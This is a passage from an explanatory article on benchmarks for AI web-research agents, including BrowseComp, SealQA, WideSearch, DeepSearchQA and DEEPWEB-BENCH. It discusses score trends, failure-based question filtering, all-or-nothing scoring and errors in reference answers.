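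Newer models don't always score higher. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.3% in April 2026, down from the 83.7% Opus 4.6 had scored two months earlier. That drop is nearly three standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

BrowseComp can still separate models of different sizes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports 90.4% for Sol, the largest model, 87.5% for the mid-sized Terra and 83.3% for the cheap Luna. Each gap is more than two standard errors. But size matters less than it did. In September 2026 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reported 84.0% for AREX-2, which has 27 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Kimi K3. AREX-2 could take up to 1,500 turns on each question.

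### What raised the scores

Developers now let agents search for much longer. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a limit of 10 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The model used far fewer tokens on most questions, but raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million helped substantially on the hardest ones. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from a higher limit. Opus 4.6 also scored 20 points higher than Opus 4.5 when both used the same number of tokens on average.

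A smaller model that searches more can outscore a larger one that stops searching early. In tests by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B made about 24 searches per question at its high reasoning setting and scored 34.6%. The larger gpt-oss-120B made about two per question at its low setting and scored 24.9%. The high setting also makes a model reason for longer, so the extra searches may not account for the whole difference.

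A long search produces more text than fits in a model's context window, the amount it can take in at once. Anthropic's harness handles this by compaction, in which Opus 4.6 summarized the accumulated text whenever it reached 50,000 tokens and continued from the summary. Other developers discard the old text, which worked much better for Qwen3.5 than a simple form of summarizing. Compaction barely helped Kimi K3, whose window holds a million tokens, so it probably matters less as windows grow. Compaction can also lose useful details. OpenAI found that summaries in long programming sessions could leave out why an earlier fix had failed.

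The third change was to divide a question among several agents. In Anthropic's version, a coordinating agent has no search tools and can only assign work to other agents. Each of those agents has its own context window and searches the web, opens pages and runs code. Opus 4.6 scored 83.7% alone and 86.6% in this arrangement, after Anthropic corrected both scores for leaked answers.

The next table adds five models, using figures from R&D World (2026), OpenAI and Steel.dev:

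| Model | One agent | Several agents | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9% | 78.4% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 86.6% | 12% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |

All six models improved. The gain for Opus 4.6 is only about two standard errors, and the gains for Sonnet 5 and Sol are smaller than that, but six gains out of six would be unusual if teams made no difference. However, developers may be less likely to publish a team result that shows no improvement.

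Inverted questions suit parallel work. In the seabird example, four agents could each take 2,500 papers and finish in about 83 hours instead of 333, though the total reading would stay the same. OpenAI reports that its parallel agents reach better results sooner but use more tokens.

Agents could also each attempt the whole question. If k agents worked independently, each had probability p of finding the answer, and the coordinator always recognized a correct one, the chance of success would be

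P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For Sol, with p = 0.904 and k = 4, the formula gives 99.99%, but the actual score with four agents was 92.2%. The formula is only a rough guide, because agents usually divide the work and a coordinator can choose the wrong answer. Still, a shortfall this large suggests the agents mostly fail on the same questions. Some of those questions may be faulty, and more agents wouldn't help with them.

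### BrowseComp-Plus: separating the model from the search engine

A BrowseComp score measures the model and its search engine together. The live web also changes, so nobody can repeat a test under exactly the same conditions. BrowseComp-Plus (Chen et al.) addresses both problems by using a fixed set of documents.

The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and asked it to find supporting pages. It returned no usable evidence for 124 of the 1,266 questions, and the researchers dropped another 137 because they couldn't download every page. The students checked the remaining 1,005 questions, of which 830 passed. To add misleading documents, the researchers had GPT-4o break each question into about seven simpler queries, then saved pages from the search results. The finished collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents per question.

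Every agent searches this collection with a retriever, a program that ranks documents for a query. The researchers compared BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which converts texts to lists of numbers that represent their meaning and finds the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's.

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches per question with Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 |
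| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 6.0 |

The better retriever raised GPT-5's score by 14 points while slightly reducing the number of searches it made. Claude Sonnet 4 was 4.7 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro with BM25 but 8.1 points ahead with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Both gaps are more than 2.5 standard errors, so changing the search tool can reverse a clear ranking, as changing the harness did on GAIA. On the live web, where developers often use their own search tools, a small lead could come from the search tool alone.

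BrowseComp-Plus also shows whether an agent found the evidence or only guessed the answer. With the better retriever, 83% of the documents GPT-5 cited were ones the students had marked as evidence, compared with 20% for the open model Qwen3-32B.

Scores on the frozen version aren't comparable with scores on the original. The collection leaves out questions whose evidence was hard to gather, which may have been among the hardest. But agents saw only five results per search and only the first 512 tokens of each. For 13.5% of questions, the answer came after that cutoff on every page that contained it. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

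The small collection may also exaggerate the value of a better retriever. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding general web pages to bring the collection to 9.8 million documents, nearly 100 times its original size. They concluded that the original size was sufficient because the retrievers and models still ranked in the same order. But for Qwen3-32B, the advantage of Qwen3-Embedding-8B over BM25 shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. They tested only two weak agents, so the results don't show how much of GPT-5's 14-point gain would remain in a larger collection.

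### The Wikipedia, Chinese and visual versions

*Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that 100,000 documents are too few, because a real search has to rank the right page above millions of plausible alternatives. Its benchmark, BrowseComp-Wikipedia, contains 232 questions derived from BrowseComp and an index of 25.6 million English Wikipedia documents. It tests whether a system can find the right pages rather than whether it gives the right answer.

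This version makes the original difficulty reproducible at a larger scale without adding a new one. It is narrower than the open web because all the evidence comes from one site with a fairly uniform style. It is far from saturated as a retrieval test. The researchers' own method found 15.3% of the needed pages in its first ten results and 36.1% in its first 100.

BrowseComp-ZH uses the BrowseComp format in Chinese. For an agent that reads Chinese well and has a search engine that covers Chinese sites, it is mostly a new set of questions. An agent whose model or search engine is weaker in Chinese may score differently on the two benchmarks.

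A separate difficulty arises when the question and the evidence are in different languages. The agent has to decide which language to search in and guess how a vague clue would be worded in that language. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) tested agents on a cross-lingual form of BrowseComp-Plus with three versions of the document collection. Results differed greatly between the collections, and the differences were consistent across agents. However, each combination of agent, retriever and collection was run only once, and the researchers note that tuning the agents for languages with less training data might narrow the gaps.

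The visual version, *BrowseComp-V³* (2026), adds the clearest new skill, which is interpreting images during a search. It has 300 questions with 383 images. An agent may have to connect details within one picture or compare several, then continue searching the web. Its tools can crop an image or search for other copies of it. People with PhD-level expertise, given up to 30 minutes per question, answered 68.0% correctly. The best system, GPT-5.2 with its own web tools, answered 39.1% correctly.

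| | Final answers correct | Intermediate goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| People | 68.0% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.9% | 62.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3% | 47.7% |

The intermediate goals are facts that a solver must establish before reaching the answer. Gemini 3 Pro established almost as many of them as GPT-5.2 but gave far fewer correct answers, since missing one fact can lead to a wrong answer when a question takes many steps.

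Images probably don't account for all of the gap between the visual and text versions. GPT-5.2 Pro, a stronger variant of the model in the table, scored 77.9% on the original BrowseComp. The visual version, however, had been filtered with leading models to remove easy questions, which would have lowered scores even if reading images were no harder than reading text.

### Artificial puzzles and persistence

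One objection to BrowseComp is that hardly anyone makes requests like these. A person who wants the name of a research boat usually knows which expedition they mean. Real research requests tend to be difficult for other reasons, such as an unclear aim, sources that disagree or an answer that needs several pages of explanation. A model could become very good at inverted puzzles without becoming much better at handling these difficulties.

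Defenders of BrowseComp can reply that its artificial questions isolate persistence. GPT-4.1 scored 93.5% when given the documents, which shows that most of the difficulty for a competent model is in finding them. An agent has to try a clue, notice that it leads nowhere and try another, as a lawyer does when looking for a half-remembered case. Ordinary requests may also be getting more like these questions. Yang and colleagues describe a shift from short keyword searches to longer requests that combine several constraints and exclusions.

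The reply justifies using BrowseComp to test one part of research, but that part involves more than "persistence". Changing the retriever moved scores by 10 to 22 points for the six models in the BrowseComp-Plus table. On BrowseComp-Wikipedia, a single carefully worded query found more of the needed pages than agents from the search company Perplexity that could browse for up to 100 turns. To write the query, a language model predicts words that the right page is likely to contain, and software removes any that are missing from the index or too common to help. Yang and colleagues designed both the method and the test, so the comparison needs repeating elsewhere, but it suggests that choosing good search terms can matter more than making many attempts.

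Every BrowseComp question is also supposed to have an answer, so an agent loses no points by continuing to search. In real work, the paper someone half remembers may not exist, so a useful assistant has to recognize when to stop. GPT-4.1 did this badly on BrowseComp-Plus. With BM25, it stopped after about ten searches and was right 14.6% of the time, while its stated confidence was off by an average of 69 percentage points.

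## Choosing questions because current models fail them

GAIA is hard because its tasks take many steps, and BrowseComp is hard because its clues are vague. Builders can also make a test harder without planning where the difficulty will come from, by writing questions, trying them on existing models, and keeping only the ones the models get wrong. This *selection by failure* works with any kind of question. OpenAI used a mild form of it for SimpleQA's single-fact questions, and BrowseComp's visual version used it for questions about images.

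A filter's strictness depends on which models the builders use, how many attempts the models get, whether they can search, and how many must fail. TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, had a simple filter. Its builders tried their draft questions on one version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and discarded those it answered correctly, according to *Benchmark Inflation* (2024). SEAL-0, from 2025, had a much stricter filter.

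### SealQA

SEAL-0 is the main part of SealQA, which Pham, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *SEALQA* (2025). Web searches for its questions return conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. One question asks which company most recently passed a market value of $1 trillion for the first time. Broadcom did so in December 2024, but a hasty reader might choose Berkshire Hathaway, which did so that August. Another asks for the valency of mercury in mercury(I) chloride. The answer is 2. The "(I)" refers to the oxidation state, which people often confuse with valency.

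Six researchers worked on the benchmark over eight months. Each question took about 45 minutes to draft, and writers revised it until several models failed it repeatedly. A question entered SEAL-0 only if GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini versions of both, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout all failed it across 10 to 15 attempts, with and without search. This left 111 questions. SEAL-HARD adds 143 difficult questions that didn't pass the filter, for a total of 254.

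| Model, with search | SEAL-0 | SEAL-HARD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 4.5% | 19.3% |
| o3, high reasoning | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 41.4% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 43.2% | 63.8% |

Pham and colleagues tested the GPT-5 models after publishing the questions, so those models could have found the answers online.

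Finding the right page is only part of the difficulty. GPT-4.1 answered only 48.0% of SEAL-HARD questions correctly when given just the pages that supported the answer, compared with 93.5% of BrowseComp questions when given the relevant documents. Search results even hurt some models. Adding Google results to DeepSeek-R1's prompt cut its score from 22.4% to 11.0%, a drop of more than three standard errors. Five graduate-level researchers, with up to 15 minutes per question, averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50 questions, and only 50.4% when they received five pages per question, one of which had the correct answer.

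### Later scores and test-time compute

Pham and colleagues report that the developers of Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi have used SealQA. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), from ByteDance, reports scores from 45.5% to 53.4% for five leading models on SEAL-0. With only 111 questions, the gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 1.2 standard errors. Two models scoring near 50% would have to be about 13 points apart for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. SEAL-0 therefore couldn't separate these five models, although they still failed about half of the questions.

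Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Web$hell*, tested OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna on SealQA in four harnesses, blocking pages that contained the reference answers. Luna scored between 64.6% and 72.0%, at least as high as GPT-5's scores on SEAL-0 and SEAL-HARD. Despite such scores, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) still describes leading models as having near-zero accuracy on SEAL-0.

Pham and colleagues concluded that more test-time compute, the computation a system spends on answering, didn't reliably help. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, o4-mini scored 6.3%, 5.4% and 4.5% on SEAL-0, while o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4%. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning over bad search results can make a model more likely to be misled. But o4-mini's decline was from seven correct answers to five, so we can't tell from these results whether extra reasoning helps or hurts.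 When the researchers gave credit if any of five attempts was right, o4-mini's score at medium effort rose from 5.4% to 16.2%, though a user would have to know which of the five answers to believe.

Some later systems did better on SEAL-0 with more computation. *Seer* (2026) raised the score of a model with 397 billion parameters from 31.5% to 40.5% by comparing 32 candidate actions at each decision. That is ten more correct answers, or about 1.4 standard errors. *Argus* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that records which evidence supports or contradicts each claim, then searches again to fill the gaps. It scored 53.2% with one initial searcher and 56.2% with eight. The same change added 12.3 points on BrowseComp. The gain on SEAL-0 was smaller, possibly because extra searchers mainly find more pages, while SEAL-0 also requires deciding which pages to believe.

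### What a failure proves

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. It fails about 500 of them, and the benchmark's builders make a test from those. On a second try, the model still has a 50% chance on each question, so it scores about 50%. The filter selected questions on which the model was unlucky, so its original score of zero on them doesn't measure their difficulty.

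If all the questions are equally hard, requiring more failures leaves fewer questions but doesn't change that score. Real questions vary in difficulty, so each additional required failure removes a larger share of the easier ones and lowers the score. If the model's chances of answering individual questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the share of questions that remain after k required failures is 1/(k + 1), and the model's expected score on its next attempt at them is 1/(k + 2).

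| Failures required | Equal questions: survivors per 1,000 | Next score | Varied questions: survivors per 1,000 | Next score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 500 | 50% | 500 | 33% |
| 3 | 125 | 50% | 250 | 20% |
| 10 | about 1 | 50% | 91 | 8% |
| 15 | almost none | 50% | 63 | 6% |

The number of questions that survive is therefore evidence of how hard the pool is. If 9% survive ten attempts, the pool can't consist entirely of questions that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly on each attempt.

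A single failure can still help sort questions by difficulty. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) estimated difficulty levels from one run and checked them against other runs. Individual programming tasks changed outcome between runs, mostly because newer models solved tasks that older ones had failed, but the levels stayed in the same order in every run.

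It is unclear from the paper how strict SEAL-0's filter was, because the 10 to 15 attempts could be a total or a count for each model. Pham and colleagues used five models, each with and without search, which makes ten combinations. A total of 10 to 15 attempts would give each combination only one or two tries, whereas that many per model would make the filter far stricter. The questions were also hard for models that weren't used for filtering. Llama 3.1 70B got none of them right, with or without search, so bad luck during filtering can't explain most of the difficulty.

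### How filters collect faulty questions

A question with a wrong reference answer usually survives a filter, because the grader marks a correct answer as a failure. Suppose 3% of a pool of 1,000 questions are mislabeled in this way, and the filter model gets 80% of the sound ones right. It "fails" all 30 mislabeled questions and 194 of the 970 sound ones. The mislabeled share of its failures is

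30 / (30 + 194) ≈ 13%.

In general, if a share e of the pool is mislabeled and the model's accuracy on sound questions is a, the share after one failure is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

A better filter model selects harder questions, but a larger share of them are mislabeled. If the model answered 95% of sound questions correctly, 38% of the questions it failed would be mislabeled. Requiring more failures has the same effect. If 3% of the varied pool in the table were mislabeled, the share would rise to about 6% after one failure and 25% after ten.

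These figures assume that the model's answer never matches a wrong reference answer and that nobody checks the questions. At least three people reviewed each SealQA question, which should have removed many errors, but some sample questions still look doubtful. One asks how many offices Google has opened in three regions since January 2022. The reference answer, 11, is the current total minus the earlier one, so it is right only if no office has closed. About 69% of SealQA's answers can change over time, so a correct reference answer can become wrong. The builders have promised regular updates.

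Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found a related problem in older language tests. They built a separate filter from each of 18 models by training many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the items, then removing items that the classifiers usually got right. In two datasets where five people had labeled each item, people agreed less on the items that remained, and stronger filter models left items with even lower agreement. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these items were hard, ambiguous or mislabeled, but in each case the comparison between models then depended on the most disputed answers.

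### Other costs of filtering

Filtering puts the models in the filter at a disadvantage. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini score about the same on all 254 SEAL-HARD questions, at 20.5% and 19.3%. On SEAL-0, o4-mini scores 4.5%, but GPT-4.1 scores zero because the builders excluded every question it got right during filtering. Phang and colleagues repeatedly found that among systems that shared a base model with the filter, all but the weakest fell several places in the ranking, and none rose. The strongest filters also made the rankings unstable. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, the strongest filter cut most scores from 80–90% to 45% or less, where guessing would give 33%. These scores were so close that a few answers could change the order.

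The difficulty can also fade quickly, because builders can only filter against models that already exist. OpenAI released GPT-5 mini about two months after SEAL-0 came out, and the model scored 41.4% on it. Old filters are also hard to reproduce. *Benchmark Inflation* tried to match TruthfulQA with new questions, but had to leave out the filtered part because the GPT-3 version that TruthfulQA's builders had used was no longer available.

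Filtering also favors odd questions. If 5% of a pool are trick questions, and a model fails 90% of those and 10% of the rest, then trick questions make up 32% of the ones it fails. One SealQA question asks for the smallest cube that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. No such cube exists, but the wording resembles a famous fact about 1,729. The question usefully tests whether a model notices a false premise, but few people would ever ask it.

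Questions designed to mislead models may also give noisier results. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) examined how a small model's answers varied with the random starting point of its training. HellaSwag's builders chose wrong options that looked plausible to weak models, and its items were about three times as noisy as MMLU's, even after accounting for difficulty.

### Choosing a better filter

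The main argument for filtering is that most new questions are of little use for comparing the strongest models. If those models get 95% of a writer's questions right, only about 50 in 1,000 are hard for them. Testing an agent on the other 950 costs money and reveals little. Filtering reduces that cost and lets reviewers concentrate on fewer questions, though it doesn't make any question more informative. It also helps writers see which ideas to drop. Pham and colleagues discarded many of their questions because leading models could already answer them.

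This is a good argument for some filtering, but not for requiring every model to fail. SEAL-0 couldn't rank GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 when it came out. Its questions became much more informative once newer models could answer about half of them.

Using several models can make a filter fairer, depending on the rule. If four models each have an independent 50% chance of answering each question correctly, selecting questions that at least one model fails retains 94% of the pool, while selecting only those that all four fail retains 6%. SimpleQA used the looser rule and SEAL-0 the stricter one. Four of SEAL-0's five filter models came from OpenAI, so the filter mostly disadvantaged one company's models. Phang and colleagues suggest combining diverse models to spread the disadvantage and possibly make the rankings more stable, but they note that this would cost more and wouldn't stop the filter from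 favoring disputed items.

Builders can also select questions by how much effort they take people, much as GAIA's builders sorted tasks into levels, so that the selection doesn't depend on a particular model's failures. Requiring a person to reach the reference answer, as GAIA also did, removes many faulty questions that would remain if builders simply kept the ones models fail. But human effort is an imperfect guide to which questions are hard for models. People gave more than half of their SealQA answers in under five minutes, and only 53% of those quick answers were right. Keeping only the questions that took people a long time would have excluded many that they answered quickly but wrongly.

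The two methods work better together. Builders can keep questions that some models fail if a person working independently reaches the reference answer. They should then measure the test's difficulty with models they didn't use in the filter, as Phang and colleagues recommend.

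## Difficulty from completeness, conflicting sources and calculation

Choosing questions that AI systems fail can make a test harder, but the answer is usually still one name or number. If a question asks for every member of a group, the agent can't stop at the first correct answer and has to judge when its list is complete. If it must calculate the answer from sources that disagree, it can find every page it needs and still get the result wrong.

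Scores on these tests are still low. In the latest results, the best systems completed about a fifth of the tables in WideSearch and earned a third of the available credit on DEEPWEB-BENCH. The difficulty comes partly from the tasks and partly from how the builders count success.

### Filling in whole tables: WideSearch

One WideSearch task asks for every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, name, country, city and venue of each. The reference table has 533 rows and five columns, or 2,665 cells, none of which is hard to look up. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang et al., 2025) describes such tasks as work a person could do if there were less of it.

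The ByteDance team adapted the benchmark's 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, from real user queries. They dropped any task that a model could complete from memory, and any that a person finished in under ten minutes or with fewer than ten web pages. On a sample of 100 tasks, people took an average of 2.3 hours and consulted 44 pages per task. The English tables average 939 cells and the Chinese ones 2,001.

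The grader matches the agent's rows to the reference rows, then compares them cell by cell. The strictest score, the success rate, counts only tables that are right in every cell, with no row missing or added. The other two scores give partial credit through F1, which combines precision (the share of submitted entries that are right) with recall (the share of reference entries that the agent found):

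F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Row F1 scores whole rows, and item F1 scores individual cells. Suppose a reference table has 100 cells and an agent fills in 80, of which 76 are right. Its precision is 95%, its recall is 76% and its item F1 is 84%, but its success score is zero because the table is not completely correct.

The table below compares the first results with August 2026 runs from OpenRouter's *WideSearch* (2026). Those runs used Perplexity's search engine with up to 25 turns.

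| | Complete tables | Item F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone, 2025 | 20.0% | 82.4% |
| o3, several agents, 2025 | 5.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, several agents, 2025 | 3.6% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 2026 | 22.0% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | 21.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | 20.2% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 2026 | 20.0% | 77.1% |

The best models now do about as well as one person on both measures, though the comparison is rough. Ten people did two tasks each, so their 20% score is four tables out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 44%. OpenRouter ran the models on about 100 of the 200 tasks and let them read only excerpts from search results, so an agent that opens full pages may do better.

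Wong and colleagues report that several people checking each other's work can score nearly 100%. This is less reassuring because the reference tables came from the same kind of process.

Agents from 2025 mostly failed by stopping too early. Working alone, o3 made about 13 searches and opened about six pages per task, and recall was well below precision across the models. When a main agent split each task among several others, item F1 rose by 3 to 7 points for all seven models tested.

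Agents may also do better if they share what they find as they work. In *AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), two agents worked on the same task and read each other's notes. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, they scored 74.2 on WideSearch (apparently item F1), compared with 69.7 for one agent and 69.3 for a team that pooled its results only at the end. These gaps are small for a benchmark of 200 tasks, but they suggest that a second agent adds little if it repeats the first one's searches.

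### What all-or-nothing scoring does

If an agent gets each cell right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every cell of a 50-cell table right about 36% of the time, because 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. The same calculation applies to a chain of steps, although here no cell depends on another.

| Chance that a cell is right | 10 cells | 50 cells | 200 cells | 939 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
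| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% | practically 0% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 39% |

To complete half of its tables at WideSearch's average English length, such an agent would need to get 99.93% of cells right.

GPT-5.6 Sol had an item F1 of 84% and completed 21 of 100 tables. If its errors were independent, it would have completed almost none, so they must be concentrated in certain tables. This is expected, since a missed row omits five cells at once and a misread instruction can spoil a whole column. The other 79 tables had an average item F1 of about 80%. Claude Opus 5 completed almost as many tables, but its incomplete ones averaged about 60%.

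WideSearch can therefore separate these two models by item F1 but not by success rate. Their item F1 scores differ by 15.8 points, which is at least 2.7 standard errors on about 100 tasks, while their success rates differ by 0.8 points, far less than one standard error. By success rate, all four models in OpenRouter's comparison are tied at a low level, which would count as stagnation, even though the same runs differ clearly in item F1.

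The right rule depends on whether the user is willing to correct the table. Sol and Opus 5 would produce a table that can be used unchecked about equally often, but Sol's tables would need much less correction overall. Formatting failures could explain part of Opus 5's low item F1, because a table that the grader's software can't parse scores zero. Wong and colleagues dropped commercial research agents from their comparison because these often returned long reports with several tables instead of the one requested.

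All-or-nothing scoring also requires the benchmark's builders to make almost no errors in the reference tables or the grader. If one reference cell in a thousand were wrong, about 61% of 939-cell tables would contain at least one error, and a correct answer would fail on them. A grader that wrongly rejected one correct cell in a thousand would fail about the same share of correct tables. Wong and colleagues found that their grader agreed with people on 98.0% of judgments. That is very good for item F1, but the disagreements could greatly lower the measured success rate, depending on how many were correct cells that the grader rejected.

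### Finding every member of a set: DeepSearchQA and WANDR

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) has 900 questions in 17 fields. Most ask for lists instead of tables, though some have a single answer. One question asks which countries had between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Almost all the questions name a date or a fixed source so that the answer stays the same. Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the reference answer, and the team settled any disagreements.

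The hardest part of compiling a complete list is often deciding when to stop searching. An agent that has found seven countries and no eighth after several searches can't easily tell whether an eighth exists. It loses recall if it stops too soon and precision if it adds doubtful names to be safe.

| System | Exactly right | All found, but with extras | Nothing right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 66.1% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 81.9% |
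| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 8.1% | 14.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5 | 59.4% | 6.6% | 19.9% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.6% | 9.9% | 12.8% | 76.9% |

The remaining answers, 13.7% for Gemini Deep Research, had some of the right items but not all, so that system included extra items almost as often as it left some out. The scoring rule again affects the ranking. GPT-5 beats Gemini 3 Pro on exactly right answers but loses on F1 because it more often found nothing. Neither gap is large enough to rule out chance.

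Some failures came from technical limits rather than poor judgment. On a question about airport punctuality, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to hold all the data, reported that it could not open Excel files, and stopped. Gemini Deep Research had the same problem but turned to other sources and got part of the answer.

Later models do better even under the strict rule. OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* (2026) reports 77.0% exactly right for Claude Opus 5, with a 95% range of 73.9% to 79.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6% with the same search engine, about 1.6 standard errors lower. Opus 5 came first of four models on DeepSearchQA but had the lowest item F1 on WideSearch in OpenRouter's harness, so a high score on one test of completeness doesn't guarantee a high score on another.

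The search budget affects scores far more than the choice between those two models. Opus 5 scored 34.8% with one turn, 58.0% with up to five and 77.0% with up to 25, while the cost per question rose from $0.12 to $3.32. With the same search engine on WideSearch, the same increase in turns raised its rate of complete tables only from 8.0% to 13.6%, because the few extra searches that can finish a short list aren't enough to check a thousand cells.

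Gupta and colleagues also raised the share of exactly right answers from 67.2% to 85.7% by sampling eight answers to each question instead of one. They don't explain how they chose among the eight, so 85.7% may be the share of questions for which at least one of the eight answers was exactly right.

Building a test like this is a lot of work because someone has to prove that the reference list is complete, which can take as long as the search itself. *Ko-WideSearch*, which introduces a Korean benchmark of 228 tables, notes that certifying a whole set takes far more effort than checking one answer.

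WANDR, a 2026 benchmark from the search company Perplexity, has no reference answers. An agent must cite evidence for what it reports, and the grader reopens the cited pages to check it. According to MarkTechPost's *Perplexity AI Releases WANDR*, the best system on its 500 tasks scored 0.363 on a "soft" version of F1 and 0.133 on a "hard" one. That system is Perplexity's own, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. Checking citations is a good way to catch invented entries, but it doesn't reveal the entries an agent never found. Discovery is the hardest part to grade without a reference list, and MarkTechPost names it as one of the two main sources of failure.

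### Calculated answers: DEEPWEB-BENCH

In WideSearch and DeepSearchQA, most of the facts are on some page and the agent has to collect them. DEEPWEB-BENCH, from Peking University, mostly asks for figures that no page states. Its 100 tasks each cover one industry and ask eight questions about eight companies or similar entities, which makes 6,400 cells in all. The questions are of four kinds, and every task has the same mix:

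| Kind | Questions per task | Example from the task on Chinese electric cars |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 1 | How many passenger cars did the company deliver last year? |
| Derivation | 4 | What was its gross profit per vehicle? |
| Calibration | 1 | Do public sources support a breakdown of its flagship model's parts costs? |
| Reasoning | 2 | How much of its operating profit do EU tariffs put at risk? |

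The reference answer to the last question is about 7% for BYD. Xie and colleagues estimate that BYD sold 45,000 cars in the EU at an average of 250,000 yuan, for revenue of 11.25 billion yuan. A 17% tariff on that revenue is 1.91 billion yuan, or 7.3% of the group's operating profit of about 26 billion. The arithmetic is simple, but it assumes that BYD absorbs the whole tariff. If buyers paid half of it through higher prices, the figure would be about 3.7%, outside the accepted range. Calculated answers are objective only to the extent that the question fixes such assumptions in advance, so each question comes with a specification of units, periods and scope.

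Sources can also conflict. Two reliable sources give different average selling prices for the carmaker XPeng because they define its business segments differently. The reference answer for the yearly change is therefore a range, from −8% to −3%. MiniMax M2.7 found both sources, reported one number without mentioning the other, and scored zero.

Some cells have no answer. For example, Qualcomm doesn't disclose the profit margin on one of its AI chips, so the correct response is "not available". Claude Opus 4.7 gave that response and received full credit. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a range of 40% to 55% with its method and received half credit. Qwen 3.6 Plus gave 52.3%, citing a blog post, and received no credit.

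A cell generally earns 1 point for an answer within tolerance (usually 10% for amounts of money), 0.5 for a partly correct answer, 0.25 for a marginally relevant attempt and 0 otherwise. A task's score is the average over its 64 cells. Xie and colleagues rejected a pass-or-fail score for each task because nearly every system would have failed every task.

### Right numbers, wrong calculation

Xie and colleagues use BYD's gross profit per vehicle to illustrate the most common failure among the stronger models. Calculating it requires the car segment's revenue (602 billion yuan), its gross margin (20.2%) and the number of passenger cars delivered (4.27 million). They report that GPT-5.5 found all three figures but applied the margin to the whole company's revenue, 777 billion yuan. Its result was 34% below the reference answer and earned half credit. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro used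 the segment's revenue and earned full credit.

The published figures contradict this account. The reference answer is 38,200 yuan, and the accepted range is 35,000 to 42,000. But

602 billion × 0.202 / 4.27 million ≈ 28,500 yuan, and

777 billion × 0.202 / 4.27 million ≈ 36,800 yuan.

The supposedly correct method gives an answer outside the accepted range, while the supposedly wrong one gives an answer inside it. A larger revenue also can't make the result smaller. Neither method produces a figure 34% below the reference answer, which would be about 25,200 yuan. One of the inputs may be a misprint, since a margin of about 27% would fit the reference answer.

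An analyst in a hurry could easily make this mistake. But the case also shows that when answers are calculated, one wrong input in the builders' own calculation can lead the grader to reward the wrong method, and nobody would notice from the final number. This error is visible only because Xie and colleagues published the derivation, as they do for each reference answer.

### Is finding the sources really not the bottleneck?

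Xie and colleagues conclude that retrieval is not what holds agents back. Their main evidence is a set of 500 failed cells, each of which two annotators assigned to one type of failure:

| Type of failure | Top four models | Other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Right inputs, wrong calculation | 31% | 24% |
| A precise figure where none is justified | 22% | 38% |
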